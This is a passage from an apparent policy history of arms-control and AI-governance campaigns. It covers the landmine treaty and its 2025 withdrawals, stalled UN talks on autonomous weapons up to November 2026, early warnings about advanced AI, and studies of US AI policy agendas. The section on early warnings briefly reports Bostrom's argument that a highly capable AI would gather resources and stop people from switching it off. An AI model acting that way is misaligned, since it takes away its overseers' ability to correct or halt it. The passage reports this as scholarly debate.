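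Gatekeepers sometimes have good reasons to refuse an issue. Depleted uranium, for example, may not be equivalent to landmines, because reviews by scientific and UN bodies mostly found that it poses small risks to civilians, though campaigners and some doctors in Iraq dispute those findings. Gatekeepers can also lose their monopoly. In *Networks in Arms*, Carpenter thought that Article 36, a small British organisation, might gain unusual influence by working between networks that each dealt with one weapon. A gatekeeper may also be able to launch a campaign but unable to win governments' votes. Human Rights Watch could fill a conference with supporters of a ban, but it had no vote in the talks that followed.

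### What the theory leaves out

The one-third rule was drawn mostly from norms that succeeded, so it cannot show how often a campaign wins over a third of states and then stalls. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a test case. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and more than 70, over a third of the world's states, have since joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states or the members of NATO has joined. Finnemore and Sikkink could reply that the campaign had enough states but not the critical ones. This is a fair answer, but it makes the rule much less useful for prediction, since a researcher can always decide after a failure that some missing state was critical. The theory would be easier to test if its users named the critical states in advance.

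Most researchers in the 1990s also chose to study norms they approved of. Finnemore and Sikkink saw the problem and noted that slaveholders had believed slavery was appropriate. Repressive practices can spread by imitation too. In 2012, Russia required civic groups with foreign funding to register as "foreign agents". Several governments later passed or proposed similar laws, and some cited foreign examples to make the laws look normal.

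Opponents of a new norm also organise, and early accounts paid them too little attention. Clifford Bob, an American political scientist, studied the gun owners' groups that formed an international alliance in the 1990s to oppose controls on small arms. When the United Nations held a conference on the illegal trade in 2001, the National Rifle Association lobbied against restrictions, and the American delegation refused any text that limited civilian ownership. The conference produced a non-binding programme of action. Small arms kill far more people than landmines do, and the causal chain is just as short, but gun owners were numerous and well organised, while no comparable group of citizens wanted to keep landmines. Alan Bloomfield later called such opponents "norm antipreneurs" and argued that they start with an advantage because existing rules already favour them, much as Baumgartner and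 his colleagues found with lobbyists in Washington.

Campaigners most often hear the objection that the main users of a weapon stay outside the treaty. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* counts 35 states that have not joined the landmine treaty, among them China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States. Supporters reply that the norm has influenced even these countries. The United States used almost no antipersonnel mines for decades after the Gulf War of 1991, and when it kept them for Korea it felt obliged to explain why, which Finnemore and Sikkink took as a sign that it recognised the norm. But the United States may have refrained because it had little need for mines. For much of that time it was fighting insurgents, against whom minefields were of little use.

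### When a neighbour invades

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a scale not seen for decades, governments near its borders began to reconsider their own promises not to use them. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine treaty, the first countries to do so. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers and that Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028.

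Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a member at war withdraw until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the suspension unlawful and accuses Ukraine of acquiring, producing and using mines, including types delivered by drone. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign and is not neutral about the treaty, but Ukraine does not deny that it has set the ban aside.

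The treaty still has 162 members after five departures, but that count is a poor measure of the norm's strength. Most members face no army that a minefield would help to stop, and have never had to choose between the treaty and what their generals consider a necessary defence. Finland, which left, has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia. Such states had never taken the ban for granted, and a well-publicised threat was enough to put mines back on the agenda.

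The withdrawals also show that the norm has not vanished. All five governments gave reasons, said that they would still protect civilians under the laws of war, and followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure. Members of the Kellogg-Briand Pact, by contrast, usually invaded other countries without first withdrawing from the pact. Whether this restraint matters to people who live near the new minefields will depend on how carefully armies mark and later clear them.

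Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than the year before and the most since 2020. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties, and half of those civilians were children. Myanmar and Syria recorded the most casualties, and neither has joined the treaty. Part of the increase comes from refugees returning to contaminated land in Syria rather than from weaker rules, and the European withdrawals from the treaty came too late to have caused much of it.

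The Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty over threats to their security, but Lebanon joined it on 1 May 2026, in the middle of an armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that Lebanon had shown interest in the treaty since the early 2000s but had cited its security situation as a reason to wait. Mines still contaminated more than 15 square kilometres of its land at the end of 2024, and Lebanon has never produced or exported them.

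## 2012 to 2026: autonomous weapons, thirteen years of talks without a ban

In 2012, several of the groups that had campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions began campaigning against weapons that choose their own targets. Armies had hardly begun to use such weapons, and the campaigners hoped for a ban before they were widely used, as governments had done with blinding lasers. By late 2026, about two thirds of states said they wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons. No such rules exist, and armies now use drones that come close to meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon and may already meet it.

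### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after a person has switched it on. Its software compares sensor data with a stored description of a target, such as the shape of a tank, and the weapon strikes when the two match. The Turkish broadcaster Anews points out that the person who activates the weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. By contrast, the pilot of a remotely operated drone may be thousands of kilometres away, but watches a video feed and decides what to fire at.

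Many weapons fall somewhere between the two. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A person has chosen the target if the pilot picks out a truck and the software only steers towards it, but not if the software can abandon that truck and find another. The two kinds of drone may look identical from the outside. A weapon can also be autonomous without AI. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that, once switched on, detect and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order, and few people object to them.

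Public debate often confuses autonomous weapons with software that helps people choose targets. According to Mother Jones, the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the war against Iran. Where software only proposes a target, an officer still has to approve the strike. Critics doubt that officers who approve targets very quickly are really making the decision, but a treaty on weapons that attack without approval would not clearly cover these systems.

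### On the agenda within a year

*Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch published with a Harvard Law School clinic in November 2012, ended years of neglect of the issue. It called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh civilian deaths against military gain, and the report doubted that a machine could do either. It also argued that a machine feels no compassion, and that a court would struggle to find anyone to punish for its crimes. Two days later the US Defense Department issued a directive it had been preparing for some time, requiring that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive did not ban any weapons, but it required senior officials to review some new systems.

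The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in London in April 2013. The next month Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN Human Rights Council, asked states in a report to halt work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the UN's whole debate about AI back to that report in an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and talks began in Geneva in May 2014.

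The campaign therefore got its issue onto an international agenda seven months after its launch, without victims, a disaster or much interest from voters. This early success is less surprising because governments had to agree to only a few days of informal discussion, which states developing such weapons could attend as easily as anyone else.

### Letters from the people who build AI

On 28 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,000 people signed at once and thousands followed. The signers included the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. They wrote that weapons able to pick out and kill people were feasible within years rather than decades. They warned that such weapons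 would need no rare materials, so they would become cheap, spread to terrorists and dictators, and turn into "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries wrote to the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They warned of a "third revolution in warfare" and asked the members to find a way to protect people from it. News reports described the letter as a call for a ban, although it did not explicitly ask for one. It came out on the day a new group of government experts was due to hold its first meeting. The UN had cancelled that meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions, and the experts met in November instead.

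Both letters got heavy coverage, but governments had already taken up the issue, so the letters cannot have put it on the agenda. They probably made the danger harder to dismiss as science fiction. The researchers had much less power than the biologists who paused gene splicing, because armies and arms companies could hire other engineers. Some signers' employers also moved closer to the military. In February 2025 Google, which owns DeepMind, dropped its published promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

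### From informal talks to a deadline

The convention's members set up the expert group in December 2016. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Progress then stopped. In 2021 delegations, India's and Cuba's in particular, objected to most of the experts' draft report, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The Belgian chair could only publish the text as a personal summary, which left that year's review conference with little to build on.

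In the same year the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for new law, after studying the question for most of a decade. It wanted states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to regulate the rest, according to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*. Both of the main gatekeepers in weapons campaigning now agreed that new law was needed. In 2023 diplomats also had a complete draft protocol to consider, submitted by Argentina, the Philippines, Nigeria and 11 others and listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

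In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. That December the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, addressed autonomous weapons for the first time, and it has returned to the subject every year since.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report on states' views |
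| December 2024, full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Consultations in New York |
| December 2025, full Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the Geneva text, with a view to negotiations |
| October 2026, First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument |

The requests became firmer each year while support stayed at about the same level, a sign of real agreement among the states in favour. Support from the major military powers shrank. Belarus, North Korea and Russia cast the three votes against in 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*, which does not list the United States among the opponents or the abstainers. By December 2025 the United States, Russia and Israel were voting even against a companion text on military AI, which asked for little more than informal exchanges of views, as a United Nations summary of the meeting shows. In October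 2026 the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea were the five opponents of negotiations on autonomous weapons, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold works for Lex International, a legal group that campaigns for a treaty, so his reports come from one side, but they give the fullest account of the autumn's diplomacy.

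### The Seventh Review Conference

The convention's members review it every five years. Before they met in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements for a possible instrument but had left open whether it would be legally binding. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticized the experts' final report for understating their progress but judged the text good enough to start negotiations.

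Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching treaty talks on AI weapons. Their plan, described in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), allowed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and required a draft protocol by the end of that year. It named no specific prohibitions. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, instead proposed 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

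On Monday, the first day, Russia blocked the agenda. Diplomats had expected it to object to observers such as the European Union taking the floor, as Løvold had written the day before in *Russian bid to sideline the EU*. By midweek the Stop Killer Robots campaign was publicising the support of 98 states for a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, put the number at around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

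The final text came out of a closed meeting that ran through Friday night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the successive drafts. A majority had backed a plan to "negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the draft called for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. By about two in the morning, the draft would have had states negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which might or might not be binding. Russia still refused, and its head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no authority to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three the drafters had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions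 and restrictions.

States therefore agreed that the expert group would spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument by consensus. This formal decision does not oblige any army to do anything. The group had already worked for three years on its previous task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". In 2028 the experts will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

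Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She also acknowledged, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), that Guterres had wanted one negotiated and even concluded before the end of the year. She regretted that procedural disputes had left no time to review how states were applying the convention's existing rules, at a time of several large wars. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, was pleased. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to find a way to act on the October vote, Anews reported.

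Campaigners were harsher. In *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, of "pushing the can down the road". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing "but could have been much worse". A breakdown might have ended the Geneva talks, although some campaigners would have welcomed that as a reason to negotiate elsewhere.

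### How the talks slow down

The convention's consensus rule lets any one of its 128 members stop a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes its deputy director for arms, Verity Coyle, accusing some states of "weaponizing" the rule. Opponents rarely need to reject a treaty openly, because they can object to an agenda or a speaker, or weaken the wording of a report that everyone must approve. Each dispute uses up some of the few weeks a year when the diplomats meet. Members last adopted a protocol in 2003, on explosives left behind after wars.

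Requiring consensus also has a benefit, because a rule that Russia and the United States had accepted would have more effect on the battlefield than one they had rejected. The members banned blinding lasers by consensus, though no major power much wanted those weapons.

Disagreement over terms is the next obstacle. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records a dispute over whether to require "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Australia, Brazil, Germany, Britain and the Red Cross supported the phrase, while Austria and Belgium would have preferred the stronger word "meaningful". Russia called the phrase subjective and unrelated to international law. The United States replied that the laws of war contain no such requirement, although its own directive requires "appropriate" human judgment. In 2018 China proposed a very narrow definition of autonomous weapons,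 covering only those that, among other things, could not be stopped after launch and could learn by themselves. Few generals would want such a weapon, so banning it would barely restrict armies.

Some of these objections are sincere. American officials argue that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and that weapons with better sensors and software may spare civilians by hitting the intended target more often than a tired soldier would. Nobody has good public data to settle the question of accuracy. A weapon that beats a soldier at recognising tanks in open country may still fail in a town, where it could mistake a man carrying a spade for one carrying a rifle.

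Autonomous weapons have become more useful to militaries during the talks, which makes agreement harder. In Ukraine both armies jam the radio signals that connect pilots to their drones, so a drone that can finish an attack alone may hit its target where a piloted one would crash. States that feel threatened by Russia have not all taken the same position on these weapons. Ukraine abstained in the 2024 vote, as did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, four of the five countries that have since left the landmine treaty. Finland, the fifth, was among the governments behind a November 2025 working paper in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots describes that group, then 46 countries, as ready to negotiate on the existing text.

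Use of these weapons has also grown, but the evidence is poor. Campaigners told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but had not been widely deployed. Mother Jones cites a UN report that drone strikes caused more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. That figure includes piloted drones, so it shows how far armed drones have spread but is little evidence of how much autonomous weapons are used. According to Anews, public information often does not show how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

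### A campaign built for landmines

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that the campaign against autonomous weapons had chosen the wrong model. It had copied a strategy that worked against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, in which activists identify a weapon, show that it breaks the laws of war, stigmatise it and demand a ban.

Rosert and Sauer saw several reasons why the strategy would not transfer. A landmine is an object that a soldier can pick up and an inspector can count, while autonomy is a function that engineers can build into a drone, a tank or a ship, sometimes through a later software update. This leaves no clear category of weapon to ban. The campaign's main legal argument, that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters, would also weaken if the technology improved. Armies stand to gain far more from autonomous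 weapons than from mines. Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to rely more on the ethical objection that a machine should not decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is. They also recommended a rule requiring human control of any weapon instead of a ban on one type.

Their point about military value has held up best. Campaigners who worked on mines face a further difficulty, because a mine victim's injuries show what caused them, but the wreckage of a drone rarely shows whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Even when autonomous weapons begin to injure and kill people, campaigners may be unable to prove which casualties those weapons caused.

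Campaigners have partly accepted the advice, and they had already reached some of it themselves. In November 2019 they published proposed treaty elements, including a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) still calls for a ban on weapons that target people, but would regulate many others. Human Rights Watch's 2020 report *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* had argued that earlier treaties offered usable models for each part of a new one, so a new treaty would depart less from past ones than critics thought.

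Their stronger answer is that they have already persuaded most governments and that the consensus rule stands in the way. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can call a conference, open to all states, on a new protocol. A majority is 65, and by August 2026 the campaign counted 66 members ready to negotiate on the existing text. Members did not use this route in November. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the convention, which was without a vote, so an opponent who attended could demand consensus again.

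The remaining choice is to negotiate outside Geneva, either through the General Assembly or among willing states, as Canada did over landmines and Norway over cluster munitions. Such a treaty would reach some important countries, since the group of 46 included France, Germany and other states that had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. It would not reach the armies using the most drones. The landmine treaty helped millions of people without the United States and Russia because most mined countries were poor states that could join it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might help in the same way if armies in countries such as Sudan had to give them up, although armed groups that buy or build their own drones would not be bound by it.

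### Two thirds of the world

Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument, about 67% of the UN's members and almost the same share that signed the landmine treaty in December 1997. In 2020 Human Rights Watch counted only 30 that wanted a ban, about 16%. The two counts are not quite comparable, because more governments can support "binding rules" than a ban, but support clearly passed the one-third level that Finnemore and Sikkink suggested and kept rising.

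The number of declarations grew quickly, as it does in a norm cascade, but no cascade of commitments followed. Unlike a statement in Geneva, signing a treaty obliges a government to change its plans. Support also depended on how specific the proposal was, since governments often accept an aim before they accept a date for it. In October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations on "an instrument". At the conference a month later, about 100 asked for a binding one, and only about a dozen supported the seven-country timetable.

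Under the one-third rule, a cascade also needs critical states. Here those states were obvious beforehand, so nobody can accuse the theory's defenders of choosing them after the failure. Five weeks before the conference, Løvold predicted that the United States and Russia would press for voluntary measures, a veto and no firm deadline. They secured the veto and kept voluntary measures possible, but the states that wanted a treaty kept a date of 2028. For the rule, this means that counting supporters predicts little where a few armies hold most of the weapons.

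Public opinion has not moved those governments either, and few people anywhere choose a government by how it votes in Geneva. A poll for the Future of Life Institute in October 2026, which Løvold cites, found that 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The institute campaigns for such a treaty, and respondents were asked about the weapons by name.

### A weaker norm of human control

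Some people involved in the talks see more progress than the missing treaty suggests. In May 2023, after nearly ten years of discussion, the Red Cross noted in *Autonomous weapons* that the expert group had set out a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limits. The United States, Russia, China and India had accepted the 2019 principle that people remain responsible, and the September 2026 elements also passed by consensus. On this view, states now share an expectation that people should control the use of force, but disagree about how much control is needed and whether to make it law.

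There is some truth in this. American officials describe their weapons as subject to human judgement, and Israel answers criticism of its targeting software by saying that people approve the strikes. Governments that recognised no norm would have less reason to give such assurances. But a norm this vague is easy to satisfy. The United States can rewrite its directive without other countries' agreement, and the drafters in Geneva could not keep the word "restrictions" even in a non-binding text.

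Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in 2018 that armies also make norms through what they build and use, often without public debate. Once many armies treat a degree of automation as normal, it becomes the standard for what is appropriate. In Ukraine that standard may already include drones that nobody can contact for the last 500 metres. If the experts write a rule in 2028, they may find it easiest to permit whatever armies are doing by then.

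## 2014 to 2022: early warnings about AI and the first government strategies

Campaigners against autonomous weapons could name the weapons they opposed, and a treaty body in Geneva was willing to discuss them. The scientists and writers who warned about AI in general in the same years feared machines that nobody had yet built, and they had no such forum. Meanwhile, governments were beginning to see AI as a source of economic growth.

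### Warnings that asked for research

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have a trivial or harmful goal, because intelligence does not determine what an agent wants. Almost any goal would give the machine a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. If it became much cleverer than its makers, they might never get a chance to correct a mistake in its goals. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a review by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, repeats his best-known example, in which an AI that manages a factory aims to make as many paperclips as possible and ends up converting the Earth into paperclips. GiveWell thought such scenarios unlikely in themselves but useful for showing how a harmless-looking goal could go wrong.

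The physicist Stephen Hawking reached a much larger audience that May. With Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek, he wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for *The Independent*, a British newspaper. They used a new Hollywood film as the occasion to warn that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but "might also be the last". The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, reproduced their complaint that "little serious research" was going on outside a few small non-profit institutes. A notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) described the article as "a call for more research". Three of the four advised a Cambridge centre that did such research, so they had a small interest in seeing more of it.

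In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute also called for research to make AI systems reliable and beneficial, in an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed. An attached list of research topics ranged from the law on self-driving cars to the control of superintelligent machines, but the letter did not mention human extinction. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and in July it granted about $7 million of this to 37 research teams. That December Musk helped to found OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that its founders presented as a safer place to build advanced AI. Critics have since accused OpenAI and other companies of racing to develop the technology.

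Two years later the institute invited researchers, company heads and philosophers to Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for gene splicing in 1975. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. Under these principles, developers should not cut corners on safety to win a race, and planning for catastrophic risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. No agency had as much control over AI research as the National Institutes of Health had over gene splicing, because companies funded much of the AI work. In August 2018 the California legislature endorsed the 23 principles in a non-binding resolution.

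### The White House considers the warning

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced four public workshops on AI, one of them on safety and control, and asked for written comments. A committee of federal officials published its conclusions that October in the report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence, reprinted the relevant passages and a sample of the comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

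The committee gave a fair account of the warning, in which a machine might design better machines until people could no longer understand or control them, with human extinction as the worst outcome. But it concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with private-sector experts that "General AI", meaning a system at least as capable as a person at every kind of mental task, was at least decades away. It also argued that the right policies in the near and medium term would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It therefore recommended that the government work on existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some research on longer-term ones.

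Most of this argument depends on the claim that the right policies would be the same either way. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that month, Baum (2016) similarly urged the two camps of AI experts to support measures that would help with both near-term and long-term dangers. The claim is reasonable for research on reliable software but much weaker for steps that take many years to prepare, such as a treaty or a licensing agency. A government that waits until general AI is close to start on them may finish too late.

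The experts who commented were divided. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main professional society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that false fears should not hold back research. It also wanted public money for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that government consider limiting the speed of automated decisions in some settings. The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. Bostrom's institute listed four research topics, including how to build a system that does not resist being interrupted. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested that public funding could help researchers start early on giving machines their users' values. In one of the bleakest comments, a Boeing employee saw "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in general AI.

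The committee recommended research, as Bostrom and Goodfellow had asked, and MIRI called the result "very promising". Few of those who gave the warning were yet asking for regulation, so 2016 was probably less of a rebuff than it looks in hindsight. President Barack Obama largely agreed with his officials. He told *Wired* magazine that general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that he had told his security advisers to worry more about nearer problems. If general AI did appear on the horizon in three or five decades, he said, later generations would "see it coming and figure it out". AI has advanced much faster than he or the committee expected. Obama left office three months after the report came out, so it is unclear how much his officials would have done about its longer-term recommendations.

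### What governments wanted from AI

Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, and dozens of governments followed. China's plan, published that July, aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion for AI in France in March 2018, and Germany adopted its strategy that November. In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on "maintaining American leadership" in AI. These documents mostly dealt with research funding, training, data and start-ups.

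Governments addressed AI ethics mainly through statements of principle. In May 2019 the 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and six other governments agreed that AI should respect human rights, be transparent and secure, and have somebody accountable for it. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Neither set of principles was binding, but the European Commission later pointed to the many existing codes of ethics when it argued for a law.

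The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem* by Lemke, Trein and Varone, the proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. The highest risk level, "unacceptable", covered systems that threatened people's safety, livelihoods or rights. Systems for education, migration or policing counted as high-risk and would have to meet legal requirements, while video games and spam filters counted as low-risk. Models with many possible uses were hard to classify this way, and European lawmakers added rules for them only during the negotiations that led to the final act.

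By 2022, specific concerns about AI had led to more regulation than general ones. In May 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition, and several American cities adopted similar bans. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train AI, citing military and security risks. Rivalry with China had led to a binding federal rule on AI hardware, while no government had a binding rule on the risk of losing control of AI.

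### Sixty-three American documents

The political scientist Daniel Schiff looked for these priorities in 63 AI documents from January 2016 to December 2020 that the US government had listed as its key strategic papers. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) uses John Kingdon's model, in which problems, proposals and politics have to come together before government acts. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and frames they mentioned.

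Of the 63 documents, 59 mentioned innovation, 57 mentioned ethics and 37 mentioned competition with other countries. But when Schiff counted how often each frame appeared, innovation was the most frequent in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. Ethics often appeared in the introduction and then received less attention in the plans, or was treated as a means to something else. The OECD text, for example, called trustworthiness "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI".

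The problem officials mentioned most was the danger of missing AI's benefits. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and whether machines act in line with human values together made up about 16% of all mentions of problems. The four most common solutions, which accounted for 53% of the total, were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and a more skilled workforce. Forty-six documents mentioned the public, but only 24 proposed involving it.

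Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, while 40 mentioned an event such as a technical breakthrough, a machine's victory at a game or a rival's move. Schiff found that the warnings of Hawking and Musk were "hardly present". General AI came up in fewer than 63 paragraphs, or less than once per document on average, so he left it out of his main comparison. The 16 problems he kept were mentioned about 4,700 times in total.

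Schiff did all the coding himself, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have labelled the paragraphs the same way. Most of the documents came from executive agencies, so the study largely missed hearings, lobbying and private meetings. It also counted a passing reference the same as a detailed argument. The 2016 report gave superintelligence only a few paragraphs, but it explained its conclusion. None of these limits seems large enough to hide a serious federal effort on general AI.

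### Who appeared in the news

Before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, newspaper coverage of AI mostly followed companies and governments. Researchers collected 13,795 articles on AI that nine French national newspapers published between January 2012 and June 2022, and used software to group passages whose words tended to occur together. The yearly total ranged from 82 to 2,925 articles. Warnings from experts became prominent in 2015, largely because of that summer's letter on autonomous weapons. In 2018, the year of Macron's strategy, the number of articles jumped, and reporters turned to national politics, investment, regulation and the rivalry between American and Chinese technology companies.

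The researchers also mapped the people and organisations that appeared together in articles from 2016 to 2019. They found four main groups: big technology companies and their bosses, French and European politicians, carmakers, and the defence and aerospace industry. Trade unionists, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee made up a much smaller group, linked to the left-wing newspaper *L'Humanité*. People can be named in an article without being quoted, so the map shows who was in the news rather than who supplied the reporters' arguments. Studies of British and Dutch newspapers have also found that industry dominated the coverage.

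Criticism of AI in France grew when there was a local case to criticise. In 2019 Nice tested facial recognition on visitors to its carnival, and newspapers reported fears about civil liberties. Between 2020 and 2022, left-leaning papers wrote about AI in terms of freedoms and regulation, while right-leaning ones wrote more about business and innovation. Stories of apocalypse were a steady theme on Facebook, making up about 5% of the French-language text on AI from 2016 to 2019, but they came mainly from groups interested in mysticism and literature. Some later posts invoked Hawking to support a conspiracy theory about a plot to enslave humanity.

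### Congress and its audience on Twitter

Schiff's second study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), is the one on social media and Congress that Signé described. It compared three sets of texts from January 2017 to December 2019: 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 articles in *The New York Times*. Software searched each text for keywords from three frames (innovation, ethics and international competition), and a text could count towards more than one.

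Schiff then used statistical models of change over time to estimate the effect of public posting on Congress. The table gives the estimated effect in the same week that public posting rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a number usually varies. The last column gives the probability of finding a link at least that strong if none existed.

| Subject of the posts | Congress's average posts per week | Estimated rise | Probability by chance |
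|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Researchers usually call a link significant only if the probability is below 0.05, so the results for ethics and competition could easily be chance. *The New York Times* had a smaller effect on Congress, about 13% overall. Congress had little influence in the other direction, adding about 2% to public posts. A second model, which measured delayed effects and included all three groups at once, gave similar results.

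The share of Congress's AI posts that touched on ethics rose from almost nothing to about half over the three years, but posts by the public do not seem to have caused this. Congress more likely heard about ethics from experts and advocacy groups. Schiff (2022) concluded in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, the dissertation that brought his studies together, that the American agenda remained mainly expert-driven.

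The effects were small in absolute terms, since a rise of 22% meant about one and a half extra posts a week from the whole of Congress. The people who used the hashtag were also not typical of the public. On French Twitter in the same period, the largest group of users posting about AI, more than a third of them, focused on technology and business news, and promoters of conferences and marketing tools were prominent. If American users were similar, Congress may have been responding to people in the industry. Schiff warned that the results show a pattern over time but do not prove cause, and that three years is a short period. The study had no separate category for catastrophic risk, so it does not show whether public alarm about extinction would have had any effect.

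### Stories and fact sheets for state legislators

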